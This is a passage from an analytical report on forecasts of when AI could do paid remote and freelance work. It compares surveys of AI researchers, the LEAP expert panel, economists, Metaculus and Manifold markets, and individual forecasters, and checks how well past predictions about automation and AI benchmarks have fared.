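The Center for AI Safety presents the index's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% alongside the job cuts as evidence about AI's ability to automate work. The Center doesn't list the score among the dashboard's inputs, but readers could easily combine the two by assuming that each project an agent passes is one a freelancer no longer gets paid for. Upwork handled $914 million of work in the third quarter of 2026. On that assumption, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% would mean $377 million in lost earnings every quarter.

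The timing of the job cuts is a reason not to do this. Employers had already attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI by the end of June, when the highest published score on the index was 4.17%. Either those employers were using AI for work the index doesn't test, or they were cutting jobs for other reasons, including what they expected AI to do later.

A more careful estimate would multiply the value of the work by three separate shares: how much of it AI can do, how much of that clients actually hand to AI, and how much of the lost income freelancers fail to replace with other work. Suppose clients hand over 30% of what AI can do and freelancers replace half of what they lose. The loss on Upwork would then be

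$914 million × 0.413 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ $57 million a quarter,

less than a sixth of the first figure. Even the 41.3% is only a stand-in here, because the index has a different mix of work from Upwork and counts projects instead of dollars. The 30% and 50% are invented, and no benchmark can supply them.

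## What experts, the public and forecasting platforms expect

Forecasters have to rely on judgment for questions that benchmarks and trends can't settle, such as whether progress will continue and how quickly clients will change what they buy. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect these judgments from AI researchers, economists, people with good forecasting records and the public. Hardly any of the survey and platform questions are about freelance work alone. Most are about larger events, such as machines doing every job that people do, and the predicted dates range from 2027 to the next century.

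### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives results from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey had all recently published in leading AI conferences or journals.

Some participants forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the "full automation of labor", defined as when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were asked to think about feasibility instead of adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

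| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the researchers also gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027, and every occupation by 2037.

The gap between the two columns is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. If the chance is 50% for tasks by 2047, it should be about 50% for occupations by then. But in Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis of the answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the chance for occupations didn't reach 20% until 2051.

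Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to differences in how they asked the questions. Participants who forecast occupations began by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures ordinary tasks.

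Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This difference can't explain much of the gap. A participant who thought there was a 20% chance of a disruption that stopped AI progress would lower a 50% forecast to 40%, which is still at least twice what the researchers gave for occupations.

Some participants may have answered a question about adoption despite the instructions. Experts can make this mistake even when they have time to check. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, which the question's wording rules out.

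Participants may also think of a job as more than a list of tasks, because an employee has to decide what needs doing and notice when something has gone wrong. This fits Epoch AI's experience that models that did well on benchmark tasks still fell short of the standard for staff. Strictly, though, deciding what to do next is also a task, so it falls under the definition of HLMI, which covers every task.

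Both definitions include surgery and installing the wiring in a house, so both dates depend on robots as well as software. A forecast for remote work alone should be earlier, but Grace and colleagues didn't ask for one.

### How the form of the answer moves the date

Grace and colleagues randomly split the participants again. Half received a probability, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The other half received a number of years and estimated the probability that the event would happen within that time.

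Half the participants were asked in what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50%, and their median answer was 2043, 20 years away. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years. Their median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, or 2063. Both halves were given the same definition of HLMI and answered in the same month.

The effect was even larger for occupations. Participants asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 70 years, while those asked for the chance within 50 years gave a median of 10%.

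The published dates also depend on how the researchers combined the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each participant's answers and averaged the probabilities for each year. A few very confident people can shift such an average a lot. If five participants give chances of 2%, 2%, 2%, 60% and 90% for some year, the average is 31% but the median is 2%.

Adamczewski used medians and combined tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski had little confidence that medians were better than averages, but was much surer that summaries should show how far the researchers disagreed. A headline year such as 2073 or 2047 leaves out that disagreement. For 2048, a quarter of the researchers gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

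A newer round of the survey may exist. In July 2025, Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). But the 2026 review still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Participants in the 2023 survey answered two years before any AI agent attempted the Remote Labor Index, so the dates they forecast are weak evidence of what AI researchers believe now.

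### An expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusual accuracy.

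Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as an AI system on commercial sale that meets two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people did the work in 2025.
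2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panel members estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then forecast the year, assuming this would happen.

| | Chance before 2100 | If it happens: 25% by | If it happens: 50% by | If it happens: 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
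| Superforecasters | 80% | Not given | 2047 | Not given |

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the experts gave 50% only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and they gave that assumption an 80% chance. Their overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

By the same calculation, the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance is about 40% by 2047. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the years are separate medians, which may not come from the same person.

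The panel's standard of quality is much higher than the one a freelancer has to meet. An AI that beat nine in ten professionals in every office occupation except one would not meet it, while a client on Upwork needs only one acceptable floor plan. The panel's standard for cost is lower, because an AI that charged $1,000 for a $200 project could still count as AGI, though no client would save money by using it. The institute also summarises the definition in a footnote as beating "the top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile.

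The same experts expected AI to handle long software tasks much sooner. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts therefore seem to expect roughly two decades between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all office work.

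The panel answered before Remote Labor Index scores rose sharply and before METR reported its November results, so some members would presumably give earlier dates today.

### When a share of people became a probability

For an earlier LEAP question, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts estimated what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030, and the average estimate was 23%. The institute's report originally misstated this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

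titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through why these are different. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The best estimate of the share is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

An expert would write 36% if they read the question correctly and 23% if they misread it. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. Since nobody knows how many others did, the published 23% can't show what the experts believed.

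The institute corrected the report after this criticism. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes because it can count those votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. titotal accepted this reason but suggested also asking for the experts' own views, and noted that the error affected only one of 18 questions.

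The 2026 question about AGI is clearer, since it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answer still depends on the panel's opinion as well as on AI progress. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 because they think their colleagues will take five years to accept it.

Other wording effects can be very large. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median changed by a factor of about 750,000 when people gave odds instead of a percentage. People find it especially hard to put numbers on remote and unfamiliar risks like this one, but the results of any public survey that uses only one answer format may still mainly reflect that format.

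### Economists agree more about AI than about the economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, reports the survey that comes closest to freelance work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026), the participants were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

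Karger and colleagues defined three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030, partly by using freelance software jobs. Participants estimated the chance that each scenario would best match what AI can do that year.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do in software | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | 47% |
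| Rapid | Surpass every freelance software engineer | 14% |

An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and as reliable as people are today. Participants could ignore regulation and slow adoption.

The groups gave similar answers. Economists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, AI experts at 62%, superforecasters at 55% and the public at 59%. Some of this agreement may come from the format. A person with no opinion who divided the probability equally among the three scenarios would give moderate or rapid progress 67%, which is not far from the public's answer.

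The scenarios also combine abilities that may arrive at different times. The rapid one includes paralegal and clerical work, prize-winning books, and robots that can help in any home or factory. An economist who gives it a 14% chance of being the best match may give different chances to its individual parts. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. One reader of titotal's post made the same complaint about the original LEAP question, whose slow scenario already had household robots loading dishwashers. The reader suspected that this ambitious baseline pushed all the answers upwards.

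Economists expected large advances in AI but predicted only modest changes in the economy. Their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2%. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth of 3.5%. But in that scenario they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed half of the fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI.

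They were cautious because earlier technologies had spread slowly, companies need years to build power plants and data centres, and an ageing population will slow growth regardless of AI. Murphy and colleagues found that the LEAP experts also expected gradual change. Their median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030.

Karger and colleagues then measured where the disagreement came from. Each participant had given a probability for each scenario and an economic forecast under it, so the researchers could separate disagreement about how likely the scenarios were from disagreement about their economic effects. They found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

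A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario 14% and expects growth of 3.5% in that scenario and 2.3% otherwise. The overall forecast is then

0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.3% ≈ 2.5%

Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28% raises expected growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. Expected growth rises more, by about 0.5 points, if the chance stays at 14% but the forecast for growth in the rapid scenario is 7%, the top of the economists' 80% range.

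This finding is about growth and employment, so it doesn't show how much experts disagree about when AI will match freelancers. But it means that a better forecast of AI's abilities would resolve only part of the argument about workers' incomes. Two economists could both expect AI to do almost any five-day programming job by 2030 and still disagree about whether programmers will earn less.

### What forecasting platforms expect

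Anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus, which scores them but doesn't take bets. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* publishes the median forecast for US employment. In December 2026, that forecast was for employment to be 1% above its 2025 level by 2027, 0.5% below it by 2030 and 4% below it by 2035.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which doesn't assume major effects from AI, projects employment growth of about 3% over roughly the same decade. Metaculus attributes most of the difference of about seven percentage points to AI. That is plausible, since its professional forecasters give AI as their main reason, but the forecast question covers a fall in employment from any cause. Metaculus has also asked for employment forecasts that assume AI stops improving, which should help separate AI's effect from that of a recession.

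The forecasters expect delays even where AI can do the work. One points out that photo-processing employment took five years to halve after 2010, although digital cameras had already made film obsolete. Another expects many jobs to survive until 2030 because a person will still have to do one essential part of each, but thinks AI will have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh this.

Employment is a poor measure of what happens on task markets. A freelancer who loses half of their income still counts as employed. The Metaculus questions about particular occupations also rely on a government survey of employers, which leaves out self-employed people. AI could take over much of the work on Upwork without changing these figures much.

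Metaculus forecasters gave Suleyman's $1 million test an 18% chance. That is closer to a forecast about earning money online, but it dates from 2024, before the most capable agents appeared. Metaculus forecasts about AI can move by many years. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median date for the public announcement of the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

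The Manifold market *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* refers to a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AI systems that companies could use like remote employees. The market resolves to yes if, by 24 December 2027, the public knows that someone has created roughly what he described, even if it isn't on sale. In December 2024, before most of the evidence about agents existed, the price implied a 61% chance.

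The criteria are ambiguous. One user asked whether the worker had to be general-purpose or could just be a software engineer, which would be much easier. Another asked whether a demonstration was enough or whether AI had to replace half of all knowledge workers. That user bet on "no" after deciding that companies would have to reorganise their work around the AI, so it wouldn't be "drop-in".

Aschenbrenner also has the final say on how the market resolves, even though it concerns his own prediction. If he announces that the workers have or haven't arrived, the market resolves accordingly. One user gave the event about 60% under this rule, but only about 50% if the question's author decided independently.

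### Why individual forecasters disagree

Individual forecasters usually explain their reasons more fully than surveys allow. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, compares forecasts by 15 people and groups, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. It compares when they expect AI to be able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. Several forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

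Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, now give some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though the group wants developers to slow it down.

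Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which attributes most of the recent doubling in the company's pace of progress to AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, so two years of progress would take about 14 months. They expect the rest of white-collar work to follow soon after AI research because better AI should speed up research further.

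Their forecast depends heavily on that one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The group hasn't established why the model was wrong. However, several simpler calculations in the same post, based on different data, also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher.

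Cotra's earlier forecasts relied on computing power instead. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train a model comparable to the human brain, and when they could afford it. The estimate gave a 50% chance of economy-transforming AI by around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved the date to about 2040. Cotra's 2026 article *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* suggests that the 2022 date is no longer Cotra's view. A Manifold user credits Cotra, not Aschenbrenner, with first describing AGI as a drop-in remote worker.

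Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but Patel changed position in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports similar concern that AI is speeding up its own development.

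Mathematics may be a poor guide to freelance work, though, because most freelance work has no automatic check. Patel's forecast for every field will hold only if AI can learn equally well without such a check, or if AI researchers find a new way to teach it.

Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long argued that automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments. If experiments take up half of all research time and can't be sped up, even instant thinking would only double the pace.

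Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that METR already sees AI bringing most of a doubling while people still do part of the research. Erdil can answer that the easiest gains may have come first. Who is right depends on how much more progress researchers could make with unlimited intelligence but the same number of chips, and data from the next year or two should help settle that.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and institutions will change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

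Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and large companies, which have to change rules and procedures before they can adopt AI. Clients on task markets can switch to AI much faster, so freelancers could feel its effects years before most salaried workers, even if the argument holds for the economy as a whole.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The best way to estimate the effect of wording is to compare forecasts that differ in as few other respects as possible.

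| What changed | What stayed nearly the same | 50% dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every task" or "every occupation" | The 2023 survey of AI researchers | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| Naming a year or a probability | The 2023 survey and the definition of HLMI | 2043 and 2063 | 20 years |
| Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, or not | The LEAP experts | 2050 and about 2057 | 7 years |
| The people answering | The definition of HLMI | 2030 and 2047 | 17 years |
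| The year of the survey | The definition of HLMI and its authors | 2060 and 2047 | 13 years |

The 2030 date comes from a forecasting exercise about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that most participants had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The definition of HLMI is uncertain here too. Epoch AI quotes a definition that refers to "every task" and thinks it includes robotics, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as covering only cognitive tasks.

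The first three rows of the table show that wording and calculation alone can move a date by 7 to 69 years. The last two show that people also disagree and change their minds. Some of the difference between groups comes from who takes part. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety, so surveys of that field tend to produce early dates.

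Kokotajlo's group forecasts faster progress than the LEAP panel, and their different definitions can't explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues require AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than the panel's standard of beating a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of them. Yet they give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' overall chance by 2039 was about 20%. The panel answered six months earlier, before much of the evidence that persuaded Lifland and colleagues, but otherwise the two groups disagree. Lifland and colleagues also disagree with Erdil, who allows an extra year and still gives a lower probability.

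A forecast can't be compared with these others if it doesn't define what it predicts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can score the prediction fairly. The same outcome could make it right under the Manifold question and wrong under LEAP's definition.

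None of these groups gave a date for AI matching freelancers across a task market, but their answers imply a minimum probability. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and that includes every freelance project. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 must therefore give AI at least a 50% chance of matching freelancers by then. The probability of matching freelancers should be much higher, because the freelance test leaves out surgery, house wiring and office jobs that depend on months of background.

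An AI could meet the LEAP panel's definition at five times a freelancer's price, while Karger and colleagues' scenarios require it to be as cheap as a person. In their survey, the average economist gave a 61% chance that 2030 would look most like a world where AI can do at least almost all five-day freelance software jobs. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to forecasting when AI could do the work on a task market, but it covers only programming. The economists answered before any agent had completed one in twenty projects in the Remote Labor Index. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most groups' recent forecasts had underestimated the speed of AI progress.

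## How past forecasts have fared

Some predictions about machines and paid work are now old enough to check. The earliest dates from 1965, and the newest are due at the end of 2026. Several of the best-known ones can't be scored because they lack a probability, a firm deadline or a way to judge the outcome.

### Predictions from 1965 to 2023

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His prediction is easy to score because it has a deadline and a single counterexample refutes it. In 1985, no machine could clean a hotel room. Simon gave no probability, but a forecaster who was 95% sure would have received a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

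Simon and Allen Newell had made a narrower forecast in 1958, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 39 years after the forecast.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, is harder to judge. It gave the widely repeated estimate that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning researchers. They trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47% is the share of US workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

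Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could do the work in 47% of jobs, within a loose time frame of perhaps a decade or two. Many people misread this as a prediction that those jobs would disappear. Nobody can score the estimate, because Frey and Osborne gave no test for deciding that an occupation had become automatable.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to check, and it has held up poorly for remote work. They gave accountants a 94% probability of automation, translators 38% and writers about 4%, because they expected creative work to remain hard for computers. Siddiq and Zhang's measure of exposure to language models reverses that order, with 0.20 for accounting and 0.80 for legal translation. Upwork posts for writing jobs fell by 32% in 2025, though AI was probably not the only cause.

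In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would reach specific milestones, as well as when they would do every task. Most of the milestone forecasts can be scored, though some details are arguable. The median dates were 2024 for writing simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, and 2026 for writing a good high-school history essay. Language models could do both by 2023. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots were still much slower then.

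The forecasters' largest error so far may be in mathematics, where they expected AI to routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top journals by around 2060. Ajeya Cotra reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

Such examples include too many early arrivals to show that researchers always expect AI too late, because a milestone forecast for 2060 can't have arrived late yet. Suppose researchers expect four milestones in 2020, 2025, 2030 and 2035, and they arrive in 2025, 2020, 2025 and 2040. Two are five years late and two are five years early, so the average error is zero. But someone checking in 2026 would see only the first three, two of which came early. It is fairer to look only at milestones whose forecast dates have passed, which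 include the laundry robot.

Suleyman wrote in July 2023 that an AI might pass the $1 million test in as little as two years. No one has published a successful attempt, and by mid-2025 the best-documented effort of this kind was Claudius, which was losing money selling items from an office refrigerator. Suleyman's forecast can't be scored, because "as little as two years" is compatible with success in 2025, in 2035 or never. Metaculus asked whether an AI would pass the same test by the start of 2030, so its forecasters' estimate of 18% can be scored then.

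### What experts and superforecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

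| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. If the group figures are treated as single forecasts, the average Brier score on these four results is 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

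Multiplying the probabilities as if the four results were independent gives about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening for the experts, and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. But the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the table is closer to one serious error about how fast AI would improve than to four separate errors. That makes it weaker evidence that the same people will underestimate AI progress next time.

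Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also predicted a lower price for green hydrogen than superforecasters did, and were further from the actual price. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect more progress in the technologies they study, which would make their forecasts less accurate when progress is slow.

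Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions suited these formulas because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. AI benchmark scores change quickly, so assuming no change would have forecast them very badly.

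The group's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

### A survey that looked one year ahead

Forecasters did much better on AI benchmarks in a survey with a shorter deadline. Starting in late 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict 11 results for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the 421 participants were mostly junior people who came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and three-quarters of them put the chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. They were not representative of the public, or even of AI researchers.

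Participants could also give an 80% range, one they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column of the table shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
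| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

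Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly what a well-calibrated group would achieve. Only about a third of participants gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. Epoch AI raised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the share in the OSWorld row may be out of date.

The two closest forecasts were close partly by luck. While the FrontierMath question was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% was close because these errors partly offset each other.

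The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them, in which case the forecast of 1.1 would have been too low.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Some participants expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because these would attract scrutiny. This second group could have been right about what AI could do and still have forecast too low a score, because published scores also depend on what developers choose to test and publish.

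Participants made the opposite mistake on SWE-Bench Verified. They knew developers competed over that benchmark and expected scores to climb until almost every problem was solved. Epoch AI found both arguments sensible and couldn't fully explain why the best score stopped at about 81%.

Four more questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, with one question for each risk category. OpenAI removed the persuasion category, so that question had no answer. It raised its ratings in the other three, and the median participant had put the chances of that at 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. The 30% was for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where participants underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

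### Forecasts due at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in spring 2026 how long the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

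AI therefore had almost eight months to add the last 18 minutes. At METR's later estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about two weeks. The experts' forecast looked far too low, but METR has since introduced harder tasks. The best 50% horizon on those is 27 hours. If success falls with length as steeply as in the earlier example (*β* = 0.6), the matching 80% horizon is only 2.7 hours. Whether the experts were too cautious or about right could depend on the choice of tasks.

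Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to revise a prediction well. In January 2026, Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra decided 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead, if a horizon that long could be measured.

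METR's figure of 27 hours for public models in November is very close to Cotra's January forecast and far below the revised one. The harder tasks may make the models look weaker than they would on the old set. But on the figures published so far, Cotra would have done better to keep the first forecast. Opus 4.6's score was a single, very noisy measurement, which was weak grounds for quadrupling a forecast.

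In January Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five others. Those probabilities imply that AI would manage about five of the ten (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had clearly done two. Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and several systems had solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra thought AI could probably produce a basic visual novel as well. AI also seemed to have managed "in spirit" to write a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal, though several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write one.

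The two tasks most like remote work for a client were organising a child's birthday party and organising a wedding for 100 guests. An AI would have to negotiate with caterers and photographers, track replies and stay within a budget. Cotra found no documented case of an AI doing the first from start to finish and considered the second far off. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, but that progress on logistics was only roughly on schedule.

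Ho gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of completing each of three real tasks at Epoch AI. Those forecasts still look sensible after the November trial, in which Hong found that no model met Epoch's standard for employees. If AI has completed none of the three tasks by the end of the year, each forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01 or less.

### Odds on the Remote Labor Index

AI Digest's survey for 2026 asked what the best Remote Labor Index score would be by the end of the year. It closed on 25 January, when the best agent had completed less than 5% of the projects. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is a play-money market on the same question. Its odds in early February were as follows.

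| Best score by the end of 2026 | Odds |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50–60% | 7% |
| 60–70% | 6% |
| 70–80% | 5% |
| 80% or more | 4% |

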